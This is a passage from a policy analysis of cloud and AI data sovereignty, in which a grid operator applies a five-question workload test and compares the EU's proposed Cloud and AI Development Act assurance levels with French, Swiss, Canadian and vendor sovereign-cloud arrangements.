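1. How much harm would disclosure do? The answer has to cover what someone could piece together from months of prompts, as well as any single prompt.
2. How much harm would an interruption do, and how soon?
3. Does plaintext have to leave the company? A backup can stay encrypted abroad, but a language model has to read its prompts.
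4. Which controls would still work if the operator received an order? Withheld documents, home keys and a tested fallback would. A promise or a setting in the operator's console might not. This question also covers altered results: would anybody notice a false answer?
5. What would a domestic substitute cost, and what would it lack?

A workload stays on domestic infrastructure if the operator needs the plaintext and its disclosure would do serious harm, or if an interruption would do serious harm before a fallback could take over. It may run on foreign infrastructure with safeguards if named controls reduce both kinds of harm to a level the company accepts. It may run there without restriction if the data is public and the company can easily manage without the service for a while.

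A trusted execution environment (TEE) counts as a safeguard, but using one does not allow a home-only workload to run on foreign infrastructure, because the operator may control the building and the machine around the TEE.

The fifth question can override the others. If a domestic substitute costs almost nothing, the company uses it even when the foreign service would pass the test. If a workload fails the test and no domestic substitute exists, the company does not run it.

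Nobody knows how likely an order is, but the company can calculate how likely it would have to be to justify paying for a domestic service:

break-even chance per year = extra yearly cost of the domestic service ÷ harm from one order.

### Applying the test to the open-weight model

The engineers' 500 daily questions are the most revealing part of the model's workload and also the smallest. They need about 8 tokens a second in the busiest hour, and the company's emergency server can produce 2,500, so the company moves all of them to that server at no extra cost. It previously sent many of them to the rented GPUs with names replaced by placeholders. The fine-tuned weights can stay off the rented GPUs too, because customers' questions about bills don't require a model trained on maintenance reports. Those GPUs run the public version of the model instead.

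The home server can also answer most of the chatbot's questions. To avoid queues, the company limits it to 80% of its capacity:

2,500 × 0.8 × 3,600 ÷ 500 = 14,400 requests an hour.

In the busiest hour, with 24,000 requests, the other 9,600 go abroad. One rented server can handle them. Suppose six hours a day exceed the limit, a rented server costs €12 an hour, and an owned one costs €90,000 a year including power, maintenance and staff time. Renting then costs

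6 × 365 × €12 = €26,280 a year.

To avoid foreign servers, the company would need two more of its own, one for the peak and one as a spare. They would cost €180,000, about €154,000 more than using foreign servers for the overflow. If disclosure of the overflow prompts would do €1 million of harm, buying would make sense only if the chance of a disclosure order were at least about 15% a year. These prompts contain no names or addresses, so the harm would probably be smaller and the break-even chance higher. The prices are assumptions, and a company with steady demand all day could easily get the opposite result.

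### The four levels in the EU's proposal

Governments must decide this for thousands of workloads, and several have written general rules. The most detailed is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill published on 3 June 2026. It would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. The criteria are in the second of the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

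At every level, the provider must have an establishment in the EU and keep its infrastructure there. Customers' data also stays in the EU, although a buyer can ask for exceptions at the lower levels.

| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Staff and support | Software | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, with one condition about software flaws | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Must meet current security standards | The provider itself, in a public statement |
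| 2 | Allowed if the provider prevents foreign access, disruption and obedience to foreign sanctions | In the EU; the buyer may ask for EU citizens | A full list of components, blocks on remote interference, and code audits for foreign security components | An independent auditor, with a "substantial" security certificate |
| 3 | Only from countries that the Commission has approved | EU citizens; support staff must live in the EU | As at level 2 | As at level 2 |
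| 4 | Not allowed | As at level 3 | No foreign company or state may control its design or maintenance | An independent auditor, with a "high" security certificate |

At level 1, providers under foreign control must guarantee that their home country does not require them to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited the flaws. China's two-day reporting rule appears to require such reports, so Chinese-controlled providers would probably fail even this lowest level, while American-controlled providers could pass.

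Level 2 is the most important for American companies, and its effect depends heavily on how strictly auditors read it. The provider must show that a foreign state's access to customer data "is prevented". An American-owned company could plausibly show this for a backup that the customer encrypts before upload, but it would be much harder for a language model that reads plaintext. The provider must also show that its foreign owner cannot make it apply foreign sanctions, unless those sanctions are legitimate under EU or national law. An auditor can read the company's statutes and contracts, but cannot easily test what its managers would do if the owner ordered them to apply such sanctions.

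For level 3, the Commission could approve a foreign country only if it meets six conditions. These include having an EU decision that its data protection is adequate, and having no measures that could force a provider to disrupt a service or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept. The United States would fail under the present text because of its sanctions and export-control laws. Many other countries also have sanctions laws, so a literal reading might leave very few that the Commission could approve.

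Level 4 also excludes European companies that run foreign software they do not control. But the annex does not cover hardware at any level, so a level 4 service could run on American GPUs. The annex also has no separate criterion for where an AI model comes from, but from level 2 upwards a provider may not let foreign-run AI systems train on data that customers generate by using the service.

### Who would assess the risk, and where the bill stands

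Member states would have to assess their public services within a year of the law's entry into force, and then at least every two years. EU institutions would do the same for their own work. Both would identify activities that help preserve "public order" in sectors such as energy, health, defence and justice, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. The choice would depend on the sensitivity of the data, the risk of unlawful foreign access and the effect of a disruption, which are similar to the first two questions of the workload test. If a service has to move, the authority would have at most 12 months to move it.

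All other public-sector activities would need level 1. A buyer could depart from the levels if no suitable recognised service exists, a similar tender in the previous year failed, or the cost would be disproportionate.

The Commission would write the method for the assessments and could set a different level if it found a country's choice inadequate. The law firm Covington writes on its blog Inside Global Tech that countries may still reach very different results for similar work, and that authorities may put off moving to the cloud until the assessments are complete.

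The grid operator's obligations would depend on its legal status. If the law treats it as a public body and the government lists its work as important for public order, it could buy only services at level 2 or above. If it counts as a private-sector entity despite being state-owned, it may carry out a similar assessment voluntarily, and the Commission could later make the assessment compulsory for its sector. The company should ask its lawyers now which status applies, because a cloud contract signed this year could still be running when the rules take effect.

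The measures in the EU's proposed cloud and AI act will not arrive soon. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of the European Parliament want the law to give Europe more control over essential technology and help European industry grow. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described the bill as a proposal. Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on a text, and the Commission's budget plan shows a start-up period from 2028 to 2030.

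### France, the Commission's own purchases, Switzerland and Canada

Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* points out that the proposal extends ideas France has already tried. France's SecNumCloud is a security qualification that ANSSI grants after an audit. Version 3.2 requires the provider to have its registered office and main establishment in the EU. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together at most 39%. Foreign suppliers may provide technology but must not be able to access customers' data.

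S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales that runs Google's cloud software, obtained the SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. SecNumCloud therefore restricts who owns and runs a service much more than who writes its software. Under the Commission's proposal, a service like this might reach level 3, but probably not level 4, because Google controls the software's development.

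The European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for its own purchases in October 2025, with a tender worth up to €180 million. The framework scores providers on eight objectives. Supply chain counts for 20% of the total, and strategic control, operations and technology count for 15% each. Legal exposure, control over data and AI, and security count for 10% each, and environmental sustainability counts for 5%. Bidders must also reach a minimum level for each objective, on a scale from 0 to 4.

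The minimum levels are essential because a weighted total can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a provider under American law scores nothing for legal exposure and full marks elsewhere. It gets 90 points. A European provider with no legal exposure that earns only half the marks for supply chain and technology gets

100 − 10 − 7.5 = 82.5 points.

If the Commission considered only the total, it would choose the provider that a foreign government can compel. The grid operator avoids this problem by not adding its five answers together, so a low price cannot make up for a disclosure that would endanger the grid.

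In November 2025 privatim, the national conference of Switzerland's data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on public bodies' use of cloud software from large international providers. For particularly sensitive personal data, or data under a legal duty of secrecy, privatim considers such software acceptable in most cases only if the public body encrypts the data itself and the provider has no access to the key. The resolution is not legally binding, but privatim's members supervise the public bodies it addresses.

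This rule suits an archive well but is very strict for AI, because an authority that follows it would have to either remove the sensitive data before using a hosted model or run the model itself. Neither the provider's nationality nor its server location would satisfy the condition on its own.

Canada openly accepts more risk. In a white paper on public cloud, the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets IT rules for federal departments, concluded that Canada cannot have full sovereignty over its data while a provider operating in Canada is subject to another country's laws. It still allows departments to use public cloud for information up to "Protected B", whose disclosure could cause serious injury to a person, an organisation or the government. Departments rely on encryption and normally store this data in Canada. More sensitive information must stay out of the public cloud.

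| Scheme | What decides whether a foreign-owned service qualifies | Consequence for a hosted language model |
|---|---|---|
| SecNumCloud 3.2 | Share of foreign ownership, and who can reach the data | A European company has to run it |
| Cloud Sovereignty Framework | Minimum levels and a weighted score | Depends on the minimum levels in each tender |
| Swiss resolution | Who holds the key | No sensitive plaintext |
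| Canadian policy | How sensitive the data is | Allowed up to Protected B, with safeguards |

A grid operator's most sensitive documents may contain no personal data, so a privacy rule like Switzerland's may not cover them. Canada's categories fit better because they include harm to organisations and the government. But these categories cover only harm from disclosure. They don't account for the harm when a public resource is unavailable, such as the outage map that customers need within minutes during a storm.

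### What the American companies sell

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell "sovereign" clouds, a label that covers very different arrangements.

Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Amazon's German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU, and its sign-in and billing systems are separate from those of other AWS regions. AWS says the service can continue if it loses its connection to the rest of AWS's network. The arrangement helps against technical failures elsewhere and makes foreign interference more visible, but it doesn't remove the American parent's legal exposure. An order to the parent could lead to a dispute over whether its European managers may refuse.

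Microsoft offers three arrangements. In its ordinary European data centres, European staff approve and monitor remote access by engineers outside Europe, and customers can keep keys outside Microsoft's systems. Azure Local runs in the customer's building and can work disconnected. Separate companies run Microsoft's software in France (Bleu, founded by Orange and Capgemini) and Germany (Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of SAP).

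Google sells a similar range: its ordinary cloud with controls on data location and encryption keys, a version run by partners such as S3NS, and an air-gapped version. Customers can also run Gemini models in their own data centres, which gives them a strong hosted model without sending prompts abroad.

The table applies the workload test to these arrangements. The last column is an estimate from the text of the bill, because no service can have a level yet.

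| Arrangement | Disclosure order to the American company | Cut-off order | Highest plausible EU level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud with European controls | Can reach plaintext; home keys protect stored data | Stops the service | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Separate cloud with an American parent | Harder to carry out, but the parent still controls the company | May continue for a time if local managers refuse | 2 |
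| European company running American software | Little to hand over, if the design keeps the supplier out | Continues, but updates stop | 3 |
| Disconnected system in the customer's building | Nothing to hand over | Continues until licences, repairs or fixes run out | Depends on who provides the service |

For a workload that needs plaintext, the important difference is between the second and third rows. An American parent can appoint its subsidiary's directors, whereas an independent European operator can refuse an instruction from its supplier. The disconnected system protects best against both kinds of order, but the customer must buy hardware and find people who can run it.

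A buyer should ask for evidence of each claim. For example, the provider could cut its European service off from the parent company for a week, with customers' auditors present, and publish what failed.

### Does ownership matter more than technical controls?

The strongest argument for ownership rules is that a government can put pressure on a parent company no matter where its subsidiary stores the data. Encryption does not solve this problem for a hosted model that people need every day, and only changing who controls the service addresses the government's legal power.

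European ownership does not guarantee this result, as the Ontario order to OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary showed. The Commission's proposal addresses this case from level 2 upwards by requiring effective legal, technical and organisational separation between a European parent and its foreign subsidiaries. Ownership rules therefore need technical checks to work, and an auditor should test whether the subsidiary can log in to the European systems.

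Opponents answer that these rules exclude the most capable suppliers. Market figures partly support them. According to the European Commission, three companies from outside the EU control more than 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* cites an older estimate that the share fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020. The two estimates evidently measure different things, but both show a steep decline.

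Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025, more than 20 times what the French provider OVHcloud invested in its whole 2025 financial year. AWS and Microsoft's Azure each offer about 200 services, while OVHcloud and Scaleway, another French provider, offer about 80. The gaps are widest in ready-made AI platforms and in tools that work together without extra programming. Raconteur warns that the law could push institutions towards certified providers that cannot support serious AI work.

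But a low market share does not show that the European services are bad. Most European businesses use the cloud mainly for email, office software, storage, databases and computing power, all of which European providers offer. The grid operator's chatbot needs only a few GPUs and a program that runs an open-weight model, so it would gain little from a long catalogue of other services. The objection is stronger for a company that wants the best hosted model or has built its software around one provider's special tools, because it would lose much more by choosing a European provider.

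Critics are right that European ownership leaves foreign technology in place. The Commission's levels don't cover hardware, and levels 1 to 3 allow foreign software. But suppliers differ in how quickly they could disrupt a service. A chip maker could stop deliveries or firmware updates, but the chips already installed would keep working. A company that runs the servers could switch them off the same day. European control of the operator therefore makes the loss gradual rather than sudden, which gives customers time to find another supplier.

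The claim that ownership rules lower security has less support. Large American providers have more security staff than almost any competitor, and their many data centres help in a disaster. When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine moved government data to foreign clouds, where missiles could not destroy it. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. OVHcloud's data centre in Strasbourg burned down in 2021, and some customers permanently lost data.

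On the other hand, Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email in 2023 after obtaining a Microsoft signing key. A US government review board found that Microsoft could have prevented the breach. These cases show the value of keeping copies in several places and managing keys carefully, which a buyer can demand from any provider. They don't show that providers from one country are generally safer. In addition to its ownership rules, the Commission's proposal requires a security certificate from level 2 upwards. The planned European certificate for cloud services does not exist yet, so national certificates or other evidence will have to suffice for now.

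Evidence on cost is thin on both sides. The Commission expects savings on IT systems and faster procurement to offset what public authorities spend on compliance. Its own quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the analysis a negative second opinion before letting the Commission proceed (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026). In its final opinion, the board still asked for the summary of costs and benefits to include the costs of migrating and adapting software. An authority that depends on specialised tools could easily spend more on the move than on several years of hosting, so a single estimate for the whole public sector would be a poor guide to its costs.

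Brackett, who argued against starting from the provider's nationality, would put technical controls first. These controls are enough for stored data encrypted with keys held in the home country, whoever owns the provider. If a service must run without interruption, a tested fallback gives more protection than any setting at the provider.

A binding US commitment, such as Chavez's proposed law limiting cut-offs, could protect customers who cannot afford a second system. A law would also be harder to reverse than a president's assurance. But Congress has not passed one, and any version would probably include emergency exceptions. It would also need to meet the EU's level 3 conditions if American companies wanted access to that part of the market.

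The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that critics of the bill, most of them from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo. They object that it treats dependence as a matter of information security and applies its stricter rules only where "public order" is at stake. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, welcomes common criteria but wants them to be "ambitious but proportionate".

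The bill's text supports Irion and Warso's view more than the claim that it excludes foreign companies. American-controlled companies could still sell at level 1 and perhaps at level 2, which may cover most public purchases. The proposal would also have authorities reward bidders who contribute to European industry, but the suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%, according to Inside Global Tech. A foreign bidder with a clearly better or cheaper offer could still win. The bill would exclude foreign-controlled companies mainly where a government has decided that the data or service is critical.

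The dispute matters less to the grid operator, which can do its most sensitive work on one server in its own building, without a European hyperscaler or a promise from the US government. Ownership matters more to an organisation that cannot run its own hardware, such as a small town or a clinic. If it has to process sensitive plaintext, a European-controlled operator protects it in ways that technical controls at an American company do not.

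### Sorting the grid operator's components

The company now sorts its four components. It splits two of them, because their workloads got different answers.

| Component | Decision | Main reason | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pages and outage map on the CDN | Foreign without restriction | Anyone may read them, and a plain domestic page can replace them within 15 minutes | The pages start to show personal or security-related information |
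| Chat page and customer login | Home only | A CDN would read names and addresses, and the company's own line has enough capacity | Junk traffic exceeds what the domestic telecoms company can filter |
| Open-weight model for engineers | Home only | The prompts are sensitive, and the home server has room for them | Demand grows beyond what the company can afford to run at home |
| Open-weight model for chatbot overflow | Foreign with safeguards | The prompts are general, and renting for a few hours is much cheaper | The rent exceeds about €82 an hour, or the prompts have to include personal details |
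| Hosted model for hard questions | Foreign with safeguards | No domestic model is as good, and the company can wait three weeks | An equally good model becomes affordable on home hardware |
| Substation edge devices | Home only, with foreign updates under home control | Images and readings can stay in the substation | The devices start to control equipment, or the vendor insists on a permanent connection |

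"Without restriction" refers to the data that the company may put on the CDN. The company still checks the public pages for unauthorised changes, as it would with a domestic provider, because a false outage notice could cause trouble. If the company later let customers log in to the outage map to check the supply to their own address, that function would need its own test and would probably move to the chat page's domestic servers.

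Three safeguards still apply when the chatbot overflows to rented servers: the gateway removes personal details, the servers run in confidential mode, and a shortage plan takes effect if those servers become unavailable. The rent limit in the table is the €180,000 cost of two more home servers divided by 2,190 rented hours. If the home server fails, the rented ones take over the whole chatbot, but the engineers switch to keyword search. The company accepts this because its engineers already have printed manuals, and an emergency exception would send the most revealing questions abroad.

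The hosted model may receive general questions, such as how to interpret a published equipment standard, but no customer details or passages from the switching manuals. The contract forbids the model company from keeping prompts. This decision is the most likely to change. Google already sells Gemini for use in customers' own buildings, but buying the hardware and licence for occasional hard questions would make sense only if the better answers were worth more than the system cost. If engineers began to need the stronger model for fault analysis, disclosing the prompts would do more harm, and the company would have to buy such a system or do without the model.

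Running a system at home does not make it independent, since the edge devices' software still comes from China. The company's second signature and the one-way sensor link make this acceptable as long as the devices only give warnings. If they opened or closed circuits, a hidden function could cause a power cut, so the company would replace them with devices whose software it or a trusted domestic firm could inspect and maintain.
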